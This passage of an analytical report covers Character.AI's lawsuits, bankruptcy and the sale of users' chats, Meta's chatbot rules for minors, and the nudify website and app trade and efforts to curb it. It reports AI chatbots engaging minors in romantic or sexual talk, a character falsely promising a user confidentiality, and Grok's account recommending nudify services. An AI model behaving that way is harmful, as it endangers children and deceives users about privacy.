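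In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others over self-harm and suicide, on undisclosed terms, before any jury or appeal court had decided the matter. Harrison Dupré (2026) mentions the settlements in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Other plaintiffs can cite Conway's order, but it doesn't bind other courts. The settlements also ended the families' chance to reveal internal documents at trial.

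### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and gradually reduced the limit. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would offer teenagers other activities with its characters, such as making videos and stories, and introduce a new age-checking system. The company said regulators' questions and news reports had contributed to the decision. It called the steps "more conservative than our peers" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

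The decision came five months after Conway's ruling, when more families were suing and regulators were asking questions, so it is hard to attribute it to the lawsuit alone. Teenagers may also have been worth less to the company by then. Dataconomy (2025) reports that use by under-18s had already declined after earlier safeguards, such as filtered characters and limits on romantic dialogue, but gives no numbers.

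The best later figures come from the company's bankruptcy. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) summarises an October 2026 sworn declaration in which Colin Adams, Anand's successor as chief executive, described the business.

| Measure | Mid-2025 | October 2026 declaration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly users | 20 million | about 12 million |
| Average time per active user | 80 minutes a day | about 120 minutes a day |
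| Monthly advertising revenue | $0.5 million (July) | $2.5 million (August 2026) |

Adams did not say when the company measured the 12 million users or the 120 minutes, so the comparison with 2025 is rough. If the figures are recent, the company lost about 40% of its users. Losing minors probably explains only part of that. About 2.1 million of its more than 21 million US accounts, or 10%, belong to people who registered as minors. Other minors may have registered as adults and left when the company checked their ages, and some adults may have left because of the advertising or the switch to cheaper AI models. The average time may be longer simply because light users left first.

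Revenue still rose. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million in August 2026, the highest monthly figure in the company's accounts, and total revenue reached $5.3 million. If teenagers had been important paying customers, subscription revenue would probably have fallen after the ban, although more marketing could have offset any loss.

The average user probably cost the company more than they brought in. August's revenue works out at about 44 cents per monthly user. Computing cost $56.1 million from January to August, or about 58 cents per user a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). A social network can show a user another hour of posts at almost no extra cost, but a chatbot company must pay for the computing behind every reply. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) makes the same point about companion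 apps generally. Under the decision rule, teenagers who chatted for hours without paying had a negative margin, so banning them may have saved money. They would have been valuable mainly to investors who hoped for profits later.

### What age checks can do

Teenagers who gave their real age are easy to exclude, but an age check also has to find those who gave a false one and those who open a new account after losing the old one. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how Character.AI would do this the day after the announcement.

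Character.AI's age checks may be unreliable, as OpenAI's and Replika's were. Adults who like cartoon characters may also write much as teenagers do, which would make the two groups harder to tell apart. A stricter system would catch more minors but would also force more adults to prove their age. Without an error rate or an independent test, people outside the company can't tell how many minors still chat on the platform.

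### Bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and Rijo reports that the lawsuits and regulators had scared off investors.

The company would have lost money even without the lawsuits, however. Computing and staff cost an average of about $9.5 million a month in the first eight months of 2026. With no legal bills or other costs, the company would still have lost more than $4 million in its best month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged in its filings that the business was unsustainable even without the legal problems. Liability probably hurt the company by making it harder to raise the money that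 covered these losses.

A new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.AI's app, brand and AI models at auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). About $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, and a court hearing was still to come, The News International reported in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023.

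The assets include users' private conversations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the sale. California's attorney general said it would include sexual chats with children and the risk scores the company gave users it had flagged. The buyer's opening offer of $10 million included no privacy limits, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). In tests by consumer groups, a character posing as a therapist had promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me", according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). Adams said the new owner was committed to keeping the company's safety standards.

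Bankruptcy also limits what liability can achieve, because a company can't pay more than it has. Once a verdict exceeds that amount, making it larger doesn't increase the company's expected loss. The intimate chats that led to the lawsuits are still worth money.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

Meta had much more money than Character.AI, and its advertising business depends on how much time people spend on its apps. Character.AI's users spent more time there each day than Instagram's users spent on Instagram, which made it a competitor worth copying. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had pushed staff to loosen the limits. Meta called the newspaper's tests manipulative and denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

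In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal standards for chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages. The standards defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the products. They allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was real and said it had removed these passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies.

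Stone's explanation is hard to accept in full, because Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Their approval shows that several departments had considered whether the chatbots could talk romantically with children and had wrongly allowed it. Because the document only sets out rules, it doesn't show how often the chatbots behaved this way.

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, which mainly concerns its social networks, produced evidence of how managers made decisions about its chatbots. According to internal messages made public in January 2026, safety staff objected in early 2024 to companions that could have romantic conversations with minors. Zuckerberg wanted a less restrictive approach than staff proposed, based on principles of choice and "non-censorship", according to notes of a February 2024 meeting. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed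 hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

These messages are colleagues' accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and said the documents also show Zuckerberg directing that explicit companions not be available to younger users. The reason given for the looser rules in the published material is a principle, not a forecast of users or revenue. As with xAI, the evidence that Meta knew of the risk is therefore stronger than the evidence that it accepted the risk for growth.

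Meta restricted teenagers' use of its chatbots in stages. Two weeks after the Reuters article, it said it was training the chatbots to avoid romantic talk with teenagers and limiting which characters they could use. In October it announced controls that would let parents turn off private chats with characters. In January 2026 it said it would withdraw the characters from teenagers until a new version was ready. The first two steps followed press coverage and demands from senators, and the third came shortly before the New Mexico trial. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a settlement with detailed commitments on identifying which users are children, according to Tribune Chronicle's *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026).

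### Regulators, new laws and the case for companions

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It asked how they make money from users' engagement, how they test for harm and how they enforce age limits. The FTC can require answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law, but this kind of inquiry carries no penalty. Its main value may be the records it collects, which could include companies' own randomised tests of romantic chatbots.

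California's companion-chatbot law took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these users or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

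The sums could be large for a small company. If California has its proportional share of Character.AI's 2.1 million minors' accounts, it has about 240,000. At $1,000 per violation, one violation for each account would cost about $240 million, nearly four times the company's annual earnings if every month matched its best. The actual total would be far lower, because each person must show an injury and most of these accounts lost open-ended chat before the law took effect. The duties to minors also depend on whether the company knows a user is a minor, which gives it a reason not to check ages closely.

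States have also used older laws. Kentucky sued Character.AI under its consumer protection law in January 2026, before 42 attorneys general joined the bankruptcy case. State legislators have introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose, who works for a technology policy think tank, argues that age verification and blanket bans would cut children off from useful tools, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

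Some evidence suggests that companions help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite one study that found that companions reduce loneliness, and others in which Replika users reported greater well-being and fewer suicidal thoughts. Self-reports are weaker evidence, because people who feel better may mistakenly credit the app, and people it harmed may have stopped using it. Benefits for lonely adults also don't show that sexual chat is safe for a 14-year-old. They are a better argument for keeping companions available to adults than for leaving children's access as it was.

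Users' attachment to chatbots also affects how a company should remove a feature. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of users in China during the introduction of national AI rules, reviews research in which people lost routines and communities, as well as software, when online services closed. Luka removed erotic chat from Replika without warning. Character.AI gave teenagers four weeks' notice and a shrinking daily limit. Many were still upset, but they had time to say goodbye.

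## Nudify websites: earnings, payments and court action

A nudify site would have nothing to sell without its harmful feature, whereas Replika and Character.AI could each remove one and still have a product. Outside pressure therefore has to make nudify sites harder to find and run, or close them.

### How the sites make money

A first-time visitor can usually make between one and five pictures for free, after which the sites sell credits or a subscription. According to ISD, a picture typically costs 10 to 50 cents in credits, which are sold in bundles for $10 to $50, and most subscriptions cost $10 to $20 a month. *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's report for the research company Graphika, describes services that call their credits "gems" or "desires". The monthly price has hardly changed since Fortune (2023) reported charges of $9.99, but customers now get more for it. Indicator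 found that by mid-2025 a growing number of sites could turn one photo into a short explicit video.

Free pictures let customers see the result before they pay. They also mean that sales figures understate the harm, because a classmate can share a free fake as easily as a paid one.

The sites pay other people, called affiliates, to find customers. One leading service claims to have paid its affiliates $2.6 million, though Patane could not verify this. ISD reports that the service offers affiliates up to 40% of revenue. If both figures are right, affiliates have brought it at least $6.5 million in sales. The operator benefits because it pays only for results and can blame affiliates for any dishonest promotion. People who were probably affiliates planted advertising documents on the websites of universities and US state agencies, which search engines tend to rank highly. Ordinary users also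 promote the tools. On TikTok, some accounts advertised one and told viewers they would get free credits for every video they posted.

### How many people use them

Three counts give a rough idea of the size of the trade. *A Revealing Picture*, a Graphika report (Lakatos, 2023), covered 34 providers. Lakatos led a study of 85 sites for Indicator in 2025, and ISD examined 181 sites in 2026.

| Study | Sites | Visitors a month | Average per site |
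| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphika, 2023 | 34 | over 24 million | about 706,000 |
| Indicator, 2025 | 85 | 18.5 million | about 218,000 |
| ISD, December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 (160 with traffic data) | 40.1 million | about 251,000 |

Thred, a news site, reports Indicator's figure of 18.5 million as a six-month total. It is much more likely to be a monthly average, since ten leading sites alone were getting nearly 10 million visits a month at about that time.

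The table can't establish whether the trade shrank and then doubled, because each team made its own list of sites. ISD's list was about twice as long as Indicator's, while its average per site was only 15% higher. ISD also included face-swap tools and general image editors that lacked safeguards, and some of their visitors must have had innocent purposes. The figures for individual sites are outside estimates, and adding them together counts a person three times if they visit three sites.

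The choice of sites matters even more for the biggest ones. Indicator put visits to ten of the top nudify sites it tracks at just over 10 million in October 2025, while ISD's ten largest averaged about 54 million a month that winter. Use is very unlikely to have grown fivefold in two months, so most of the gap probably comes from which sites each group counted. Indicator's figure is more useful for measuring change because Indicator compares the same kind of site over time. That figure had risen by 4% in six months.

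Revenue is harder to measure than traffic. Indicator estimated that the trade might be worth up to $36 million a year, based on a subset of the sites and excluding sales on the messaging app Telegram, where many nudify bots operate. The figure is possible. It works out at $3 million a month, or about 16 cents for each of the 18.5 million visitors, so roughly one visitor in 60 would have to spend $9.99 each month. But the total is very sensitive to spending per visitor, with each cent more or less changing it by about $2.2 million a year.

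### Where the visitors come from

ISD traced 161 million visits to its ten largest sites between December 2025 and February 2026.

| Source | Visits | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Ordinary search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% |
| Paid search results | 1,406 | under 0.001% |

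Direct visits come mostly from people who type in the address or use a bookmark, though a link in a private message may also count as direct. The large share of direct visits suggests that many customers come back. Indicator also found that the most popular services seem to have steady repeat customers, and that they often find new ones through adult websites and content creators.

Social media and display advertising together account for only about 6% of visits. Removing all of this advertising would reduce the largest sites' traffic by somewhat more than that, because people who first arrive through an advertisement may later return directly. Smaller sites have more to lose because they can't rely on an established name. The advertisers that Indicator found on Meta's platforms were typically sites of this kind, with tens of thousands of visits a month. Advertising bans may therefore do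 more to stop new competitors than to reduce traffic to the largest sites.

### Meta's advertisements and Google's search results

In June 2025 Meta promised to crack down on advertisements for nudify tools. It also sued a company behind a network of these tools. Indicator's *Exposing nudifier and undress apps* says the newsletter's reporting played a role in the decision to sue. The advertisements continued. By early December, Indicator had found more than 25,000 on Meta's platforms that year, including at least 9,156 that had run since 10 September. It then found at least 4,431 more that had appeared since 4 December.

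Researchers found many advertisements that Meta's checks had missed. Nobody outside Meta knows how many advertisements it rejected or how many people saw the ones it let through, so these numbers are not enough to judge whether the checks helped.

Enforcement did change what the advertisers wrote. Patane found that they now avoided words like "undress" and promised "spicy" or "sultry" videos beside blurred pictures of women. They also used harmless-looking web addresses that led to the real service. Vaguer advertisements probably attract fewer customers, which would be a small gain. Some of the newer advertisements were scams that led to services that never delivered the promised nudes.

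Heavy promotion does not necessarily attract many people. On X, about 45,000 accounts, most of them probably automated, posted more than 74,000 messages for a single nudify service in eleven months. In a sample that Patane checked, hardly anyone responded. YouTube's rules forbid links to sexually explicit sites, but it sent 1.8 million visitors to the ten largest sites ISD examined, compared with 1.3 million from X.

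Google offers a clearer comparison, because it controls both paid and ordinary search results. In December 2023 it told reporters that it was removing nudify ads that broke its rules. Two years later, the ten largest sites got almost no visitors from paid search. That could be because Google blocks the ads, or because the sites don't need to buy them while ordinary results bring over 13 million visits a month. ISD found links to nudify tools on the first page of results at Google, Bing and Yahoo. Many led to articles ranking the "best" tools, some on unrelated websites, including one about crochet.

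Search is therefore the largest source of visitors that an outside company could reduce. Ding and colleagues report that state attorneys general have written to search engines as well as payment companies. Hiding the results would do little to stop customers who already know a site's address, but it would make a first visit less likely. AI chatbots can refuse to help people find these services. ISD asked six of them for a list of nudify apps, and all six declined. One was Grok, but Patane saw Grok's account on X recommend and link to such services when users asked which tool had made a picture.

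### Sign-in and hosting

In July 2025 Lakatos found that 53 of 85 nudify sites let customers log in with their Google accounts. In December, six of the ten leading sites that Indicator checked still offered this option. The samples differ, but neither suggests that Google had withdrawn its sign-in service from most nudify sites. Withdrawing it would add a step for new customers and remove a familiar logo that makes a site look respectable. It would be unlikely to close a site, since the operator could ask for an email address and password instead.

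Hosting matters more, because a site can't run without it. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites. In ISD's larger sample of 181 sites, Cloudflare served 104 and Vercel served 28. ISD saw no sign that such companies knew what their customers were doing. A few of them could disrupt most of the trade at once, but they would have to act together and keep acting, because the sites use standard software that an operator can quickly move to another supplier.

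A supplier can bring down a site by withdrawing its service, as happened to MrDeepfakes in May 2025. The site had grown partly because Reddit banned a deepfake forum with more than 90,000 subscribers in February 2018. Many of those subscribers moved to MrDeepfakes, according to Ding and colleagues, and there they could watch and trade fakes and get technical help with making them.

The closure of MrDeepfakes removed a large archive, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that activity then rose on other deepfake forums. It had little effect on the tools, because the site was mainly a place to share finished videos and learn techniques. The 4% rise in visits to leading nudify sites covers about April to October 2025, a period that includes the closure. A forum is also harder to rebuild than a nudify site, because its value lies in its archive and members, while a nudify operator needs only a model,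 a web address and a way to take money.

### How customers pay

In August 2025, 47 attorneys general wrote to payment companies asking them to cut off this trade. No published figures show how many accounts the companies closed as a result. When ISD scanned the 181 sites in its study in March 2026, it found references to Square on 39, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20. Visa's branding appeared on 19 and Mastercard's on 14. These counts cover only names and logos. ISD did not check whether the sites could take such payments, and an operator may display a logo just to look trustworthy. ISD found no evidence that the payment companies knew about this use of their services.

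ISD examined 28 of the busier sites more closely and traced their payment pages to the companies behind them. Card payments often went through a cryptocurrency intermediary. The customer sees a normal card checkout, but the site receives cryptocurrency. This makes it hard for the card company to identify the business getting the money, which it must do before it can cut that business off.

A month before the attorneys general's letter, Lakatos reported that some sites took card payments through intermediaries, including cryptocurrency companies, so the letter didn't cause this practice. To stop these sales, a card network has to set rules for the intermediaries, but many of their other customers are buying cryptocurrency for lawful reasons.

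Customers can also pay with Stars, Telegram's in-app currency, which they can buy through Apple's App Store or Google Play and spend on a nudify bot. At least four of the 28 websites accepted Stars, and many bots on Telegram accept nothing else. Apple and Google both ban apps that make non-consensual nudes, yet their payment systems indirectly help to fund this trade. Neither store can easily tell how someone will spend Stars, but Telegram is better placed to know because the bots run on its service.

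These indirect payment routes probably cost the operators money. One site with more than a million visitors a month recruits private individuals to pass on customers' payments, advertising earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. An operator with reliable card processing would hardly need these recruits. Some customers must also give up when a payment looks strange or takes too long, but nobody has measured how many.

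### San Francisco's lawsuit

In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of the 16 most-visited nudify sites. The sites had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*. One site had advertised that men didn't need to waste time taking a woman on dates when they could use the site "to get her nudes". The city sued under laws against deepfake pornography and CSAM and under California's unfair competition law.

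Chiu's office first had to identify the operators, which it did partly by contacting companies whose search engines or payment services the sites used, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. In March 2025 the city amended its complaint to name owners it had identified and add more sites. By 2 June, ten sites had gone offline or become unreachable in California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Some companies that sell and manage web addresses had agreed to help take the sites down.

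The first settlement was with Briver LLC, which the city says ran two of the sites. Briver agreed to pay $100,000 and never to operate such a site again. Two average sites would earn that much in about six weeks if the 85 sites in Indicator's study earned $36 million a year. Briver's revenue isn't public, but its sites were among the most visited, so they may well have earned more than average. The permanent ban is a stronger deterrent because it takes away future earnings and a court can punish violations, but it applies only to Briver and its owners.

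The case then moved slowly. In a February 2026 interview, Chiu said that 11 sites had closed, "at least in California", and that there had been two settlements (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). The city expected default judgments, which a court can issue when a defendant doesn't respond, against at least three other companies. Two of the three have Estonian company names, and collecting money from a company abroad can be harder than winning the judgment.

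ISD found that this kind of arrangement is common. It identified 14 companies behind the sites it studied, and none was registered solely in a country with transparent ownership rules. One of the busiest services was registered in both England and Belize, while its terms of service specified Estonian law. ISD also found at least 12 groups of sites that appeared to share an operator, which would let the operator send customers to another site after losing one.

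Legal experts told the Daily Journal that lawsuits like this one could bring broader free-speech challenges under the First Amendment (*San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case*, 2025). A defendant who never appears in court can't raise that argument, so default judgments could close sites without settling the constitutional question.

### The case against Clothoff

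Victims rarely sue the sites themselves. Chiu said it is almost impossible to find out which site produced an image. One exception is a 17-year-old from New Jersey, who says a classmate used Clothoff in 2023 to turn an Instagram photo of her at the beach into a fake nude. Indicator reported that her complaint names AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd. She and her parents allege that Clothoff lacked the safeguards needed to prevent CSAM and synthetic NCII (Mealey's, *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into ‘Hyperrealistic’ Porn*, 2025).

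The case also targets Telegram, which hosted bots that gave people access to Clothoff, according to India Weekly's *Teen sues 'ClothOff' developer over fake nude images*. This could matter more than the claim against the operator, since Telegram is much easier to find and has much more to lose. The family has help from Yale Law School, New Jersey 101.5 reported. Without such help, few victims could pay to sue an overseas company that may never respond.

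Clothoff had kept operating after Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) linked it to three similar sites and traced their financial networks. Together the four sites had received tens of millions of visits in four months. In October 2025, when news of the teenager's lawsuit appeared, Clothoff's main address received 1.98 million visits, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025.

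News coverage may have caused part of that rise, but the first reports appeared in the second half of October, so they are unlikely to explain all of it. Clothoff may also have moved customers to its main address from others it owned, or gained customers from sites that had closed.

### Traffic before and after

The October figures best fit that third explanation, displacement. Clothoff gained about a million visits a month compared with its earlier average, while Indicator's ten leading sites together gained only about 400,000 in six months. If Clothoff is one of the ten, as seems likely, the other nine lost visits overall, although the two comparisons start from slightly different periods.

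San Francisco's suit may have reduced the use of nudify websites as well as moving users elsewhere. The 16 sites it first targeted together averaged about 33 million visits a month in early 2024. In May 2025, after several of them had closed, ISD counted almost 21 million visits to 31 sites. That is about a third fewer visits across a longer list, which suggests that use of the websites fell. But the two lists differ, and some of the largest sites of 2024 may have lost customers for reasons unrelated to the suit.

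Website figures also miss people who moved elsewhere. ISD found at least 36 nudify bots on Telegram, and some operators tell customers in advance where to go if Telegram removes their bots. Other people download free AI models and make the images on their own computers. They don't need a host or a payment company, so pressure on websites has almost no effect on them. Running a model takes more effort and skill than uploading a photo to a website, so closing an easy site is most likely to deter casual users, and probably makes some of them stop. Many of the teenagers who use these tools on classmates may be casual users.

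Shutting down a nudify site does the most good when its customers can't easily find another, but the bigger services are still easy to find. In September 2026, New York's district attorney seized 12 sites with sexual fakes of 1,200 people, according to Cole's *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026). Less than three months later, researchers could still open nine of the ten most popular nudify sites from at least two EU countries, despite a new ban, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). Six fully undressed the person in a test image without asking for payment.

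## App stores: Tumblr in 2018 and nudify apps in 2026

A nudify website that loses its host can quickly move to another, but an app that Apple or Google removes has fewer alternatives, so removal is a stronger threat. In 2026, though, most of the removals that became public came after someone outside the two companies had found the apps.

### What a store can do to an app

Apple's reviewers examine an app before it appears in the store, and they can reject later updates, as they did with Grok in January 2026. Their guidelines leave much to their judgment. Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of App Review, wrote that he kept the guidelines "gray on purpose" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*). This let reviewers judge new kinds of apps and gave dishonest developers no fine print to exploit.

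If Apple finds that an approved app breaks its rules, it can warn the developer or remove the app. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' policy changes, describes a procedure Apple added in June. Apple notifies the developer, the developer submits a plan, and Apple may remove the app until the developer shows that it complies. 9to5Mac's *Apple says ‘random or anonymous chat’ apps no longer welcome* reports that some kinds of app, including random or anonymous chat, get no warning. The harshest penalty is closing the developer's account, which takes down all of the developer's apps.

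Stores also affect how many people find an app, since they rank search results, suggest search terms and sell ads beside the results. Age ratings are supposed to keep some apps away from children, but both companies base the ratings on what developers say about their own apps.

Each store keeps up to 30% of what people pay inside an app, so removing a popular one costs the store money, though the amount can be small. One video app that undressed women in a test had earned about $1 million since its release, so the two stores together would have kept at most $300,000.

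### Tumblr's ban on adult content

Apple removed the blogging service Tumblr's app from its App Store in November 2018 after child sexual abuse material appeared on the service. The next month, Tumblr banned all adult content. The timing suggests that the removal prompted the ban, although Tumblr may have had other reasons.

The ban went far beyond the CSAM that had caused the trouble, which was already illegal. Much of what Tumblr now prohibited was lawful sexual material for adults. A broad ban is easier to enforce than a narrow one, because moderators don't have to work out whether each person in a picture is an adult who agreed to appear. It is also easier for a store to check. But people who had broken no rule also lost their work and their audience.

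Tumblr's traffic fell after the ban, but the drop is poor evidence of how much abuse the ban prevented, since some users left because it also removed lawful material.

An app that only undresses people plainly breaks both stores' rules, and it can't remove the offending material and keep operating as Tumblr did. Most of the apps that researchers found in 2026 therefore looked like something else, such as a video maker or a face-swapping toy, and many of them did have that other use.

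### How many apps, and how much money

On 21 January 2026 Google's store had at least 55 apps that could undress a woman in a photo, and Apple's had 47. Since 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps. These counts come from the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*. The group's researchers searched for words like "nudify", and also tried apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had shared. They uploaded AI-made pictures of clothed women and asked each app to remove the clothes or put the woman's face on a nude body. If an app had no free features, they looked at the templates it advertised.

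Tech Transparency Project's April study, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, looked at how people find nudify apps. The researchers ran seven searches in each store and tested the first ten results of each. In Apple's store, 18 of the 46 different apps could show a woman nude or scantily clad, and in Google's, 20 of 49 could. The searches included "undress" and "deepnude", so the share of about 40% does not apply to image apps in general.

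The advertisements are stronger evidence that the stores steered people toward nudify apps. Someone who searches for "face swap" may only want a joke picture, unlike someone who searches for "nudify". In Apple's store, the first result for "face swap" was an advertisement for an app that let users put a clothed woman's face on a topless body. Apple's suggested search terms led to nine nudify apps, and Google's led to two.

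In October the Tech Transparency Project published a third study, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026). The download and revenue figures for all three studies come from AppMagic.

| Study, 2026 | Apps | Downloads | Revenue | Revenue per download |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 64 | 705 million | $117 million | $0.17 |
| April | 38 (18 Apple, 20 Google) | 483 million | $122 million | $0.25 |
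| October | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | $0.71 |

These totals cover all use of the apps since their release, so they are a very poor guide to the demand for fake nudes. One app in the January study lets people try on clothes in a photo and had more than 10 million downloads, most of them presumably for that purpose. An app whose templates undress a person at a tap had a little over 10,000.

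October's totals are much higher mostly because of which apps were counted. Those apps averaged about 41 million downloads each, so they must include some very popular general-purpose ones. The list also includes apps that could add only a bikini or lingerie, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026). Sherman attributes $3.9 billion to Apple and Google, but that figure is the apps' revenue. If users paid that amount, the two companies' share would be at most about $1.2 billion.

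### What the stores removed

Apple and Google usually removed some of the apps soon after someone sent them a list.

| Flagged in 2026 | Apps flagged | Apple removed | Google removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 47 Apple, 55 Google | 28 | 31 |
| April | at least 18 Apple, 20 Google | 15 | 7 |
| June | at least 43 | 43 between them | (included at left) |
| July | 13 | at least 3 | – |
| October | 135 | 25 | 6 |
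| November | a network of over 400 apps and websites | 19 | – |

The table gives Apple's count for January, while the Tech Transparency Project counted 27. Indicator had flagged the apps removed in June and reported their removal. Tate's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026) describes the cease-and-desist letters that San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sent both companies in July. Apple's response comes from InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The October removals, made while the researchers were still working, come from a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *科技巨頭防線失守？* (2026). AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) gives Apple's figure for November.

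In January the stores removed 59 of 102 listings, or 58%, and Apple warned other developers that their apps could also be removed. In October the stores removed 31 of 135 apps, or 23%. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the companies became more lenient, because the October list had more apps with obvious innocent uses and the stores may have removed more apps after the study ended.

### Whether removal lasts

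Some evidence suggests the pressure was working by summer. In March 2026, ISD searched both stores for terms that promoters of nudify apps commonly use and easily found such apps. In June, the same searches no longer returned them, and ISD concluded that both stores had taken action.

The October study makes that result look less impressive. By then both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", but the researchers found 135 apps by searching for terms such as "AI video generator". Blocked searches could explain much of what ISD saw in June, even if many of the apps were still on sale. The blocks are still useful, because they stop a teenager who has heard the word "nudify" from finding an app in one step.

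October's 135 apps can't be compared directly with April's 38, because in October the researchers looked at about twice as many search results and used different terms. But the apps were still easy to find nine months after the first removals. The counts also don't show how many removed apps had come back under another name.

Nudify apps kept working on the researchers' test phones after Apple and Google removed them from their stores. Removal therefore reduces the number of new users but does little about existing ones, who leave only when they lose interest or the developer shuts the service down.

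Warnings may have had a more lasting effect on apps with other uses. In January, the video apps DreamFace and Collart had produced nude videos from a picture of a clothed woman, and a face-swap app called RemakeFace had put a woman's face on a topless body. When the researchers retested all three on Google Play for the April study, none would make a nude. They would still show the woman in a bikini, which the Tech Transparency Project considers a violation of Google's rules. Three apps are a small sample, and the researchers could only retest apps that were still in the store. But these developers had a product worth keeping, and they stood to lose less by changing it than by being removed from the store.

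Pressure on one app doesn't necessarily change the technology behind it. By the spring, Grok's own app refused to undress women in the researchers' tests. But a small app in Apple's store that used Grok to make images produced a picture of a topless woman. Its developer said he hadn't known Grok could do this and had since tightened the app's moderation.

Age ratings were a particularly weak barrier. For the October study, the researchers created four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy and turned on parental controls for one account in each store. With the controls on, the Apple account could still download 24 nudify apps and the Google account 51, 商傳媒 reports. One face-swap app was rated for ages four and over, although its icon showed a sex act. The researchers could subscribe to it from a 13-year-old's account, and the linked parent account received no notification. Google says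 that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets its ratings, but the coalition can't rate an app correctly if the developer describes it falsely.

### Why removals tend to follow press reports

A developer's description of an app rarely shows what it can do. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested 155 apps that let users put any face on any body. They gave each app four pairs of AI-generated pictures, each pairing a clothed person with a nude body, and varied sex and skin tone in case a filter recognised some bodies better than others. According to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*, 109 of the apps could produce synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and another 16 blocked only some attempts. In Apple's store, 80% of the tested apps had no safeguard, compared with 59% in Google's.

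None of these apps was described as a nudify tool, so a reviewer who read only the descriptions would have missed them all. Uploading one nude picture to each app would have exposed most of them. A small university team did this by hand, and two of the largest companies in the US could surely do the same before approving a face-swap app. They missed these apps largely because they chose not to pay for more checking.

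Apps that hide their purpose are a harder problem. In November, Wired exposed a network of disguised apps. A remote server controlled whether each person saw a harmless tool, such as a language tutor, or a deepfake generator. People who came from an explicit advertisement on Meta's platforms seemed more likely to get the generator. The operators had been publishing apps for about a year, sometimes dozens a week.

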